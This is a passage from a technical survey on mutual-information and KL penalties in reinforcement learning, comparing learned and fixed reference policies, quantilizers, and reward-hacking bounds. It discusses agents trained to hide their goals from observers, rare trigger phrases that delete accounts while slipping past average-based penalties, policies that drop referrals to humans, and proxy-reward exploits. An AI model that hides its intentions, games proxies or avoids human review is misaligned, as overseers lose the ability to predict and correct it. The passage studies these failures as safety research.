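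Cundy and Ermon estimate the leak by training a second model to predict the sensitive variables from the action. If that model is weak, it can miss information that a better adversary would find, making the policy look more private than it is.

The same kind of term can train an agent to hide or reveal its goal. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent, Alice, that knows which of two goals will earn a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching Alice. Alice's reward also includes a multiple of the information that each action carries about the goal, given the state. A positive multiple encourages Alice to signal the goal, and a negative one encourages Alice to hide it.

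They calculate this information as a KL divergence from a "base policy", their term for Alice's average behaviour over the goals. This average is an optimized prior, not a trusted base.

In a small grid with a goal in each upper corner, the version of Alice trained to hide its goal walked straight up and turned only when it had to. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when Alice signalled. In another game, Alice could take a detour to a master key that opened both doors. The hiding version took the detour from about half of its starting positions. Bob had previously reached the right door first or tied nearly every time, but now did so well under half the time.

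This version assumes that Bob can see both Alice's states and actions. Strouse and colleagues also give a version for observers who see only the states. In either version, zero information means that Bob cannot do better than chance using the observations it assumes at a single step. When there is some information, Bob may still fail to decode it.

Penalizing the mutual information between an agent's goal and its actions encourages the agent to hide its goal. This is useful against a competitor, but people who oversee the agent also infer its goals from its actions. Strouse and colleagues suggest that agents trained to share their intentions would be easier for people to understand and predict. The penalty could therefore make oversight harder.

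### Predictable and robust control

An agent that uses little information can also be less sensitive to errors in its observations. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) limits how many bits a policy takes from its observations over an episode. The agent compresses each observation into a representation, and only the part it could not predict from its previous representation and action counts toward the limit. The predictor is trained together with the policy, so it acts as an optimized prior conditioned on the recent past.

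If the total information is at most $C$ nats, the agent's expected return would fall by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ if it stopped observing and relied on its predictions alone, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. This bound is informative only when $C$ is below 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, that allows about 0.02 nats per step, but a simulated walker in the experiments used 0.21 nats (0.3 bits) per step. The evidence that the method makes such agents robust is therefore mainly experimental.

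In those experiments, the walker earned a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative at the same bit rate. Compressed policies were also more robust when the researchers removed observations, altered them adversarially, made a simulated body heavier or reduced friction. The main drawback is that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained for.

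In two simulated driving tasks, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car ahead, because overtaking and tailgating require precise information about other cars. But limiting information does not by itself guarantee caution, since an agent that ignored other cars completely would use even less information about them. In early runs of the overtaking task, the agent often crashed, so the researchers added a penalty of 50 for each crash to the reward. The robustness tests changed only the observations or the physics, so they do not show what happens when the reward is wrong.

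Pacelli and Majumdar (2021), in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*, give a guarantee for each pair of states instead of an average. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output can change when the input changes slightly. Suppose that the reward for each action changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance between states, and that a robot's estimate of its state is wrong by a distance $d$. Under the exponential formula, the probability of any action then changes by a factor of at most

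$$e^{2\beta l d}.$$

Half of the exponent comes from the change in the action's own reward and half from the change in $Z(s)$. With $\beta l=1$ and $d=0.1$, the error makes any action at most 22% more likely.

In simulations of a small quadrotor with noisy state estimates, an intermediate β gave better results than a standard controller that treats the estimates as exact. Pacelli and Majumdar analyse a fixed prior and note that the theory still applies when the prior must equal the marginal. Either penalty can therefore provide this kind of robustness, which comes from β and a smooth reward. The smoothness assumption excludes rewards that jump when a small detail of the state changes.

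### Which exploits it deters

A mutual-information cost can completely deter an exploit that works in only a few states. For example, suppose there are eight equally likely states and an honest action that earns 1 in all of them. Each state also has its own exploit, which earns a proxy reward of 2 in that state and 0 in the others. Always choosing the exploit that works would earn 2, but it requires ln 8, or 2.08, nats of information about the state.

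To find when "always honest" is optimal, we need a condition on the prior. For a given prior, the best policy has the value $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_s[\log Z(s)]$, which is concave in the prior. Moving a little probability to action $a$ raises this value only if the average of $e^{\beta r(s,a)}/Z(s)$ is above 1. A prior is therefore optimal exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{Z(s)}\right]\le 1\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

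with equality for the actions it uses. The equality means that the prior matches the marginal. The inequality also covers actions with zero probability.

If the prior puts all its probability on the honest action, $Z(s)=e^\beta$ in every state. Each exploit earns 2 in one state and 0 in seven, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}+7}{8\,e^{\beta}}\le 1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (e^\beta-1)(e^\beta-7)\le 0.$$

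"Always honest" is therefore optimal up to β = ln 7, or about 1.95.

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly above that point. By symmetry, we can give all eight exploits equal shares of the prior. $Z(s)$ is then the same in every state and linear in the exploits' total share, so the best total share is either 0 or 1. Just above ln 7, the agent stops taking the honest action and chooses the right exploit seven times out of eight.

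The table compares this agent with one whose fixed base policy chooses the honest action 92% of the time and each exploit 1% of the time.

| β | Right exploit, optimized prior | Right exploit, fixed base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 1.9 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 89% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 98% | 18% |

Below the threshold, the optimized prior does better than the fixed base. Above it, the optimized prior does far worse.

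The threshold also depends on how many states an exploit works in. If a single exploit earns 2 in $k$ of the eight states and 0 in the rest, the same calculation gives a threshold of $\ln\frac{8-k}{k}$, which is 1.10 for two states and 0.51 for three. An exploit that works in four or more states is worth using at every positive β, and one that works in every state requires no mutual information, like $x$ in the earlier example.

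A hard limit on mutual information deters these exploits less reliably than a cost does, because the agent can use whatever information the limit allows. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, prove a bound that we can use to calculate the effect. In a one-step problem, a policy with at most $I$ nats of mutual information satisfies, for every positive β,

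$$\mathbb{E}[r]\;\le\;\max_a\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_s\big[e^{\beta r(s,a)}\big]+\frac{I}{\beta}.$$

At β = ln 7, the first term is 1, so the agent can earn at most $1+I/\ln 7$. With a limit of 0.1 nats, this bound is 1.05. The agent can reach it by attempting an exploit about 7% of the time and picking the right one in seven of every eight attempts.

The earlier Fano-type bound allows a reward of up to 1.44 here. Pacelli and Theodorou show that this bound is a special case of their own, which is never looser because it uses the whole distribution of costs instead of a single threshold. For sequences of decisions, they also use the fact that a good controller keeps the state within a narrow range, which leaves less for the sensor to detect. In a simple control problem with moderate sensor noise, their bound reached over 80% of the known optimal cost.

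#### Dropping cautious actions

The abrupt change at ln 7 shows that an optimized prior can drop an action altogether. This is especially likely if the action is slightly worse than an alternative in every state, and a proxy reward may score a cautious action that way.

For example, suppose the help-desk program can refer a ticket to a person. A reply earns 1 on every ticket, and a referral earns 0.9 because it takes staff time. The average in the optimality condition is then $e^{-0.1\beta}$ for referrals, which is below 1 for every positive β, so the optimal prior never refers a ticket. With a fixed base policy that refers 20% of tickets, the program still refers 18% at β = 1.

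Starting from the same 20%, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reduces the odds of a referral from 1:4 to about 1:600 in fifty rounds. If referrals also catch serious mistakes that the reward leaves out, that protection disappears too. Mutual information doesn't reflect the loss, because it is zero both for a program that never refers and for one that refers a fixed share of tickets at random.

### Rare triggers

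Another weakness is that mutual information is an average over states, so behaviour in rare states has little effect on it. Suppose a program treats all tickets alike, except that it deletes the customer's account whenever a ticket contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in one ticket in 10,000, the mutual information is

$$-0.0001\,\ln 0.0001-0.9999\,\ln 0.9999\approx 0.0010\text{ nats}.$$

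A limit of 0.05 nats would allow a program of this kind to delete accounts on 0.87% of all tickets.

A limit on average KL divergence from a fixed base is almost as weak here. If the base policy deletes accounts with probability one in a million on every ticket and otherwise behaves like the program, the program's average divergence from it is 0.0001 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.0014 nats. About 0.0010 of this is mutual information, and the rest is drift.

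The KL penalty deters deletion more than these averages suggest, because the reward from the trigger is also confined to the rare triggered tickets. On such a ticket, the divergence is 13.8 nats. At β = 1, the reward for deletion must therefore exceed the reward for the alternative by 13.8 before an optimal policy deletes half the time. At β = 5, the difference needs to be only 2.8.

A likelihood-ratio cap applied in each state does not depend on how rare the trigger is. With a cap of 10, the probability that the program deletes the account on a triggered ticket is at most one in 100,000, however much reward the deletion brings.

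Privacy researchers have found the same problem with averages. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes an example by Geoffrey Smith, which we can apply to a random 64-bit key. One system reveals the entire key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. A second system always reveals the first nine bits. The second system leaks slightly more mutual information, 9 bits compared with 8.17. But an attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is at least 1/8 with the first system and about one in 36 quadrillion with the second.

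Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret. For a policy, it equals

$$\log\sum_a\max_s\pi(a|s).$$

The program with the trigger has a maximal leakage of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, far more than its mutual information of 0.001. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) measures each outcome separately, because an average guarantee may not be enough in areas such as healthcare. By this measure, a single deletion leaks ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

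Issa and colleagues also objected that mutual information had no clear meaning in terms of what an adversary could guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) gives it one, but that meaning still involves an average over outcomes.

These stricter measures would help designers find a rare trigger. However, they are all zero when the action does not depend on the state, so they cannot detect an exploit that works in every state. They solve the problem of averaging, but not the separate problem of which reference to choose.

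### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with limited output?

Designers can also limit information by giving an agent a narrow output channel. An optimizer that can send only $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ messages to choose from, so its output carries at most $n$ bits about the state. A critic of quantilizers has argued that a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ performs as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into $n$ bits, give or take a constant number of bits.

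The quantilizer does at least as well if the base distribution favours short descriptions. The best strategy that fits into $n$ bits then has a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$ for some constant $c$, so a quantilizer with $q=2^{-(n+c)}$ will choose that strategy or one that scores at least as well.

In the other direction, the optimizer can use a pseudo-random number generator to list samples from the base distribution. About one sample in $2^n$ is in the top fraction $2^{-n}$, so the optimizer must search roughly $2^n$ samples to find one. It can then specify that sample's position in the list with about $n$ bits. The critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure, because researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were generally dissatisfied with that approach.

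The main reply is that the comparison depends on the base distribution. Almost all random motor commands would make a coffee-making robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small $q$ to be useful. But if people operating the robot by joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.25 over a model of those people would succeed every time, provided its ranking were accurate.

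The reply accepts that this quantilizer is also equivalent to an optimizer with limited output. It resembles a superintelligence that can send only two bits, used as the random seed for the model of the human operators. The superintelligence can then choose the best of four human-like attempts, so it succeeds 94% of the time. The reply adds that the two designs might still differ in safety, because a superintelligence inside the system could try to tamper with the hardware, for example by flipping bits in memory.

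The choice of base matters even more for harmful strategies. Suppose someone can describe a disastrous plan in 20 bits. Under a base distribution that favours short descriptions, the plan's probability is about one in a million, and a quantilizer with $q=2^{-20}$ could choose it every time. If the base instead models people who would choose the plan once in a trillion cases, a quantilizer with the same $q$ would choose it at most about once in a million.

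In coding terms, an action with probability $\rho(a)$ under the reference takes about $\log_2(1/\rho(a))$ bits to specify. Under a trusted base, actions that people rarely take have long codes, so they use up many of the bits the agent is allowed. An agent that optimizes its prior also chooses the code, so if one exploit works everywhere, the agent can assign it a code of zero bits.

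## Experiments with learned references in people, animals and simulated agents

An agent that optimizes its prior gives short codes to the actions it takes often, so it should fall back on those actions when it is short of time or memory, even in states where they are wrong. Psychologists have tested this prediction on people and mice, and machine-learning researchers have built the same kind of prior into simulated agents.

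These experiments measure reward, speed, performance after a change of environment, and how well a model fits behaviour. They can show that a learned reference is efficient or realistic, but because none of them has a misspecified reward or a hidden cost, they can't show that it prevents harm.

### Falling back on the usual key

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On each trial, participants saw one of three images and pressed one of three keys, learning from feedback which key was correct. They completed three tasks, each comparing two conditions.

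| Difference between the conditions | Where a habit would show | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One image appeared 90 times instead of 30, so its correct key was needed more often | Choice between two equally bad keys on the other two images | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key became correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key | Choice between the two correct keys on those two images | 0.31 and 0.34 |
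| The deadline fell from two seconds to one, while one key was correct for two of the three images | Wrong presses of that key on the third image | 0.32 |

The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The choice between equally rewarded keys gives the cleanest test. By the exponential formula, the ratio of their probabilities is

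$$\frac{\pi(a_1|s)}{\pi(a_2|s)}=\frac{\rho(a_1)}{\rho(a_2)}\;e^{\beta\,[r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_2)]}.$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and only the reference matters. If a participant uses one key twice as often as another overall, the model predicts the same two-to-one preference here. Softmax, the usual choice rule in reinforcement learning, makes each probability proportional to exp(β × reward). This is equivalent to using a uniform reference, so it predicts no preference.

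Participants preferred the key they needed more often, but showed no such preference in the control conditions. Lai and Gershman randomized the roles of the keys, so a preference for one keyboard position cannot explain the result. A fixed reference could also favour one key, but that preference would not change from block to block as the participants' preferences did.

The shorter deadline reduced policy complexity and reward by about half a standard deviation each. A softmax with a lower β would make more mistakes on every image, but the participants made significantly more mistakes only on the image where the usual key was wrong. People with more complex policies also took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67, whereas the softmax predicted the opposite.

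Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of images at once. People preferred the frequent key however many images they were learning, but this preference grew only slightly, and perhaps not steadily, as the number of images increased.

The habit was often useful. When one key was correct for every image, participants with simple policies gained more reward the more they favoured it. A fully optimized prior would put all its probability on that key at every β, as it does on an exploit that works in every state. Participants leaned toward the key but fell far short of this optimum. Most earned less than the best possible reward for their level of complexity. Several versions of the model fit the data too similarly to clearly tell which was best.

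### What happens as β approaches zero

Liu and Gershman point out that the two models differ most when β is small. A softmax agent then chooses uniformly at random, while an agent with a learned reference repeats its most frequent actions.

Liu and Gershman's experiment made this difference large. Participants saw one of six images and pressed one of seven keys. For each image, one number key was correct and earned 1 point, while the other five number keys lost 0.18. The letter E, which they called the "safety" key, earned 0.2 for any image. Participants were told the correct keys in advance, so the main difficulty was remembering them and pressing them in time. They had 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds to respond, with 96 trials at each deadline.

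By our calculation, an agent with an optimized prior would press the safety key on every trial for these rewards when β is below about 1.4. At β = 1, a softmax agent would press it on only 15% of trials, close to the one in seven expected from random pressing.

Liu and Gershman recruited 101 people and analysed 75, after excluding those who missed the deadline on 20 or more trials. With shorter deadlines, participants pressed the safety key more often, used simpler policies and earned less, which fits the learned reference. However, 13 of the 75 earned much less than the 0.2 points per trial that the safety key guaranteed, even though they used six or seven different keys. Their behaviour looks more like a softmax with a small β. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants remembered the rewards inaccurately, which the paper's model does not include.

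The key is "safe" only in the sense that its reward is certain. If pressing it also caused harm that the points did not reflect, then at β = 1 the agent with the optimized prior would cause that harm on every trial, and the softmax agent would do so on 15% of trials.

These habits also matter for a base policy that imitates people. If help-desk staff work against short deadlines, they will probably give their usual replies too often, including on tickets where those replies are wrong. A policy trained to imitate their records would learn this pattern along with the behaviour the designers trust.

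#### Considering only a few actions

Outside the laboratory, people rarely consider every possible action. Liu and Gershman simulated an agent that considers only some of them, in a task with 16 states, 32 actions and random rewards. The agent first drew a few actions, then found the best compressed policy over that set. When the policy had to be simple and the set was small, the agent did better if it drew actions in proportion to their average value across states than if it drew them uniformly. A statistical correction for this biased sampling removed the advantage.

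A small set of actions works like a prior that gives every other action zero probability, so the agent can never take those other actions, even when one of them is right. In the experiment with seven keys, participants who used more keys tended to have more complex policies (correlation 0.67).

### Arm movements and dopamine

The same model applies to continuous movements. In *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, Deng and Haith (2024) asked 28 people to reach toward seven targets spaced 20° apart. In some blocks, the central target appeared on 70 of 100 trials, and reaches toward the other targets shifted toward it. The shift was about 7% of the distance from the central target for the non-dominant hand and 4% for the dominant hand. Deng and Haith attribute the difference to a lower information capacity in the brain networks that control the non-dominant hand.

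If the cost of an error grows with its square, and the reference is a normal distribution centred on the repeated direction $s_0$, the average movement toward a target at $s$ is

$$\frac{\beta s+\epsilon s_0}{\beta+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is one divided by the variance of the reference. A narrow reference therefore pulls movements harder, and a larger β weakens the pull.

The model predicts a smaller shift in fast movements, which leave little time to correct a bad start. Deng and Haith estimated that the penalty for an initial error is 6.7 times as large in a fast movement as in a slow one. They chose β so that the model gave a shift of 3° for slow movements toward a target 30° away. With the higher error penalty, the predicted shift falls to about 0.5°. In earlier data from 16 people, the shift appeared in slow movements and was absent in fast ones. So haste can weaken a habit rather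 than strengthen it if it raises the penalty for mistakes.

In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak (2024) looked for signs of a learned reference in the brain. They reanalysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. Correct answers earned water, and in each block the reward was twice as large on one side as on the other.

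The mice earned close to the most reward possible for the complexity of their policies, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. A model that included each session's marginal action distribution fitted their choices much better than one without it. However, Gershman and Lak estimated that distribution from the same choices, so any lasting preference for one side would improve the fit similarly.

They also examined dopamine, a brain chemical whose release after a reward is thought to signal how much better the outcome was than expected. If the brain also charges for policy complexity, this signal should take the form

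$$\delta=r-V-\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a)},$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. The dopamine response was indeed larger after more water, smaller when the mouse had reason to expect a reward, and smaller after an action that was more specific to the stimulus. The last effect is hard to isolate because such actions also tended to earn more water, with a correlation of 0.53. But the model fitted worse without the complexity term, so that term explained something beyond the size of the reward. The recordings cannot show whether the weaker dopamine response causes mice to adopt simpler policies.

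### Faster learning in games and robots

Researchers have mainly used learned references in simulated agents to improve learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for varied actions, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. This bonus can waste effort when some actions are rarely useful. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) replaced the uniform reference with a running average of the agent's own behaviour, from which the agent also draws its exploratory actions.

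One experiment compared a learned reference with soft Q-learning, which has a uniform reference, and a deep Q-network, which has no penalty, on 19 Atari video games. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0% and human performance was 100%. After 50 million steps, the median score with the learned reference was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than the deep Q-network's. The learned reference matched soft Q-learning's final score in about half the steps.

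When the methods were compared by their best scores, the learned reference ranked first in 11 games, soft Q-learning in five and the deep Q-network in three. In *Alien*, the deep Q-network reached 102% of human performance, while the learned reference reached 40%.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether the gain came from better exploration alone by giving soft Q-learning the same exploration method in eight of the games. This helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from how the penalty changed the agent's estimates of future reward.

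The penalty faded during training because β increased as those estimates improved. With a large β, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. The experiment therefore shows that a learned reference can speed up learning, but the reference barely constrains the finished agent.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also note that their method might fail when an action is essential once but usually brings a penalty, because the action's prior probability may become so low that the agent never tries it. An optimized prior drops referrals at the help desk for a similar reason. The researchers' agent handled a small grid world in which it needed one move exactly once, but they expect problems if the penalty is too strong. They suggest mixing some uniform exploration into the agent's behaviour, which amounts to setting a minimum probability for every action by hand.

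Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, in an algorithm called MIRACLE. They compared it with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm whose reference is implicitly uniform. The two implementations differed only in the reference, and they ran each experiment with ten random seeds. MIRACLE consistently earned more reward on the simpler simulated robots and sometimes on the more complex ones, with a large advantage on a four-legged robot called Ant. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that MIRACLE may not always help, because it favours actions close to past ones.

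This comparison isolates the effect of learning the reference, but the alternative was a uniform reference, not a trusted base policy. A uniform reference gives a destructive movement the same weight as any other movement of the same size. If a learned reference performs better than a uniform one, designers learn little about whether to give up a base policy they chose because it avoids harm.

### Default policies with restricted observations

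A learned reference that sees part of the state can give more behaviour a low KL penalty. Suppose a walking robot meets eight equally common postures, each requiring a different leg movement. Relative to a reference that sees nothing, choosing the right movement incurs a penalty of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, at every step. A reference that sees the posture can predict the movement, so walking incurs no penalty. If this reference cannot see which of two equally likely targets the robot should reach, only the turn toward the target incurs a penalty, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

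Galashov and colleagues hid information such as the target from the default policy. They found that training this policy alongside the agent sped up learning on some tasks, because the agent could reuse movements across goals. They measured success by the tasks' own rewards.

*Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) describes a related hierarchical method by Tirumala and colleagues that separates high-level task decisions from low-level actions that do not depend on the task. The method's KL penalty encourages the agent to reuse the low-level behaviour.

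### When the environment changes

Malloy and colleagues wanted agents that still perform well when conditions differ from training. Their capacity-limited actor-critic keeps a running estimate of the mean and variance of the agent's actions and uses the resulting normal distribution as the reference. Unlike the Atari method, it keeps the penalty throughout training.

The first test used a chain of five states. In each state the agent chose a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving forward depended on how that number compared with a hidden value. The researchers redrew the hidden values every 50,000 steps from a distribution with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. An agent could therefore learn that numbers near 0.29 were usually good, even before it knew the new values. The capacity-limited agent did worse than the others immediately after a change but recovered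 quickly and overtook them. The researchers had designed the task to bring out this advantage. The hidden values affected only the agent's movement and added no hidden penalty.

They also trained agents to balance a double pendulum and to control an Ant robot, then changed the friction, mass, applied force and gravity by up to 5% in one test and by 5% to 10% in another. The capacity-limited agents kept most of their performance, while soft actor-critic and a version with a fading penalty lost much more. The advantage was clearer for the Ant, although that test used only eight trained agents. As with robust predictable control, the physics changed but the reward stayed correct.

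Wu and Sims found a clearer trade-off in two grid worlds, one where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and one where it walks along a cliff. Each agent trained on 20 versions of a world in turn, for 100 episodes each. A stronger mutual-information penalty reduced the drop in reward after each switch but also lowered the agent's eventual reward. Some of the apparent robustness may come from slow learning. Under the strongest penalties, reward sometimes rose after a switch because the agent was still learning the general task.

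In these worlds, an agent loses 10 points of reward for falling into a hole and 100 for stepping off the cliff. The agents therefore had a reason to use information near the dangers, and their policies stayed furthest from their average behaviour in places such as the path above the cliff.

A small calculation shows how this could change if the cliff's penalty were missing from the reward. On the standard map, the shortest route is one step up, 11 steps to the right and one step down, so 85% of the moves are to the right. But from the starting square, a step to the right goes over the cliff. Suppose that, according to the proxy reward, a fall costs only the usual 1 point for a step and returns the agent to the start. For a fixed reference $\rho$ and no discounting of future rewards, the probability of stepping off the cliff from the start is then

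$$\rho(\text{right}\,|\,\text{start})\;e^{-\beta}.$$

The future rewards cancel because the agent ends up where it began. The table gives the result at β = 1.

| Reference | Probability of "right" under the reference at the start | Probability of stepping off the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Move frequencies on the shortest route | 85% | 31% |
| Uniform over four moves | 25% | 9% |
| Trusted base that rarely steps off | 1% | 0.4% |

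With the 100-point penalty back in the reward, all three probabilities are practically zero, so an experiment that kept the penalty would find no difference between the references in how often the agent fell from the start. To test whether a reference protects against a hidden penalty, researchers would have to leave the penalty out of the reward during training and count the falls separately.

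## Experiments on reward hacking with a fixed base policy

Three studies have tested reward hacking with a fixed base policy. In each, the agent trains on a flawed proxy reward, and the researchers measure the true reward separately.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What a proxy maximizer learned |
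|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Position to the right | −1 for each time step | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a charge for time between two bumpers | To trap the ball between the bumpers |

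To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to imitate them. The recordings covered 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 was substantially better than a network that imitated every episode. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than this imitator. Most of the protection therefore came from imitating people rather than from selecting the best episodes.

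Video Pinball is the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applies, because its hidden effect can only be harmful. But the guarantee assumes that the agent samples from the base distribution itself, while Carey's networks learned from a limited number of recordings. With $q$ = 0.01, only about four pinball games would remain to learn from. In Hopper, the network also used the average of its predicted movements instead of sampling one. It could therefore make movements that no player had made, and the likelihood-ratio cap no longer holds for such a policy.

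### A proxy that is informative under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward over the behaviour they have in mind. Maximizing the exact opposite of the true reward would also lead to bad results, but nobody would call that reward hacking, because the opposite of the true reward is not a reasonable proxy.

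Their definition uses the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, the distribution of states and actions that a policy $\pi$ visits over time, with later steps discounted. A proxy is correlated if its correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

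In the earlier two-state example, suppose the exploit $x$ has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 2. The two rewards are equal for the other actions, and the base policy takes $x$ only 1% of the time, so their correlation is still 0.83. The base policy's true reward is 0.485. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's true reward falls below this level when β exceeds about 2.8, and the policy then counts as reward hacking.

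#### The lower bound

Let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be a policy's average true and proxy rewards, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

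The chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio under the new policy, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right]-1.$$

The proof of the bound expresses both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, then subtracts $\kappa$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean zero and variance $1-\kappa^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

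In the two-state example, the policy that always takes the right action has a chi-squared divergence of 1.02 from the base policy. The bound guarantees that it improves the true reward by at least 0.24, and the actual improvement is 0.515. For the policy that always takes $x$, the divergence is 99. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.63, and the actual loss is 1.485.

The bound suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. A larger λ strengthens the penalty, unlike a larger β, which weakens it. In the example, the optimal policy for this objective takes $x$ 5.6% of the time and has a true reward of 0.89. A KL-penalized policy with the same proxy reward takes $x$ 14% of the time and has a true reward of 0.63. The chi-squared penalty does better because it grows in proportion to the likelihood ratio, whereas the KL penalty grows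 only with the ratio's logarithm.

However, the bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the bound cannot guarantee any improvement, even though a better policy exists within the base policy's range. Designers can then avoid reward hacking by keeping the base policy, but they gain nothing from the proxy.

#### What chi-squared implies for hidden costs

The same inequality limits a hidden cost $c$ without any assumption about its correlation with the proxy:

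$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[c]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}[c]+\mathrm{sd}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}(c)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}.$$

To use a chi-squared limit, designers need to know the average and standard deviation of the cost under the base policy, which is more than a likelihood-ratio cap requires but less than a KL limit does. A chi-squared limit of 147 is the same as the earlier Rényi limit of 5 nats at order 2. Under this limit, the probability of an event can rise from one in a million to 1.2%, or from one in a billion to 0.04%. Making a disaster a hundred times rarer under the base policy makes its worst-case probability about ten times smaller.

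### Similar actions, different states

The bound compares occupancy measures, while the usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state the agent visits. The two can differ greatly over a sequence of decisions.

Suppose a program runs a help desk for 1,000 steps, and at each step it can shut down the phone line for the rest of the run. The base policy does this with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, and a new policy does it with probability 1 in 100. The two policies otherwise act alike. While the line is open, both policies almost always leave it open at each step. But on average, the line is closed for 5% of the run under the base policy and 90% under the new one.

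The divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.036 nats while the line is open and zero once it is closed, which averages 0.0036 nats per step over the run. The divergence between their distributions over open and closed states is 2.4 nats, more than 600 times that average. A penalty on the action divergence stops accumulating as soon as the line closes, even though the harm continues.

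Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no general formula for penalizing action probabilities can avoid this problem. For any divergence from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function that converts its discounted average into a penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the base on the penalized objective but earns less true reward. Designers could still find a penalty strong enough for a particular environment, but they would have to know how strong a penalty its dynamics require.

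The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, because its actions do not affect which prompt it sees. With the KL divergence, they are also equivalent if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment also affects what happens next.

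### Results with occupancy penalties

Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the base policy's states and actions from the agent's. Its output estimates the log likelihood ratio, which the algorithm uses to adjust the reward. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) and tested it in five environments:

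- **Traffic.** Self-driving cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward favours short journeys. A car that stops on the slip road raises the average speed by keeping the motorway clear, but traps everyone behind it. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
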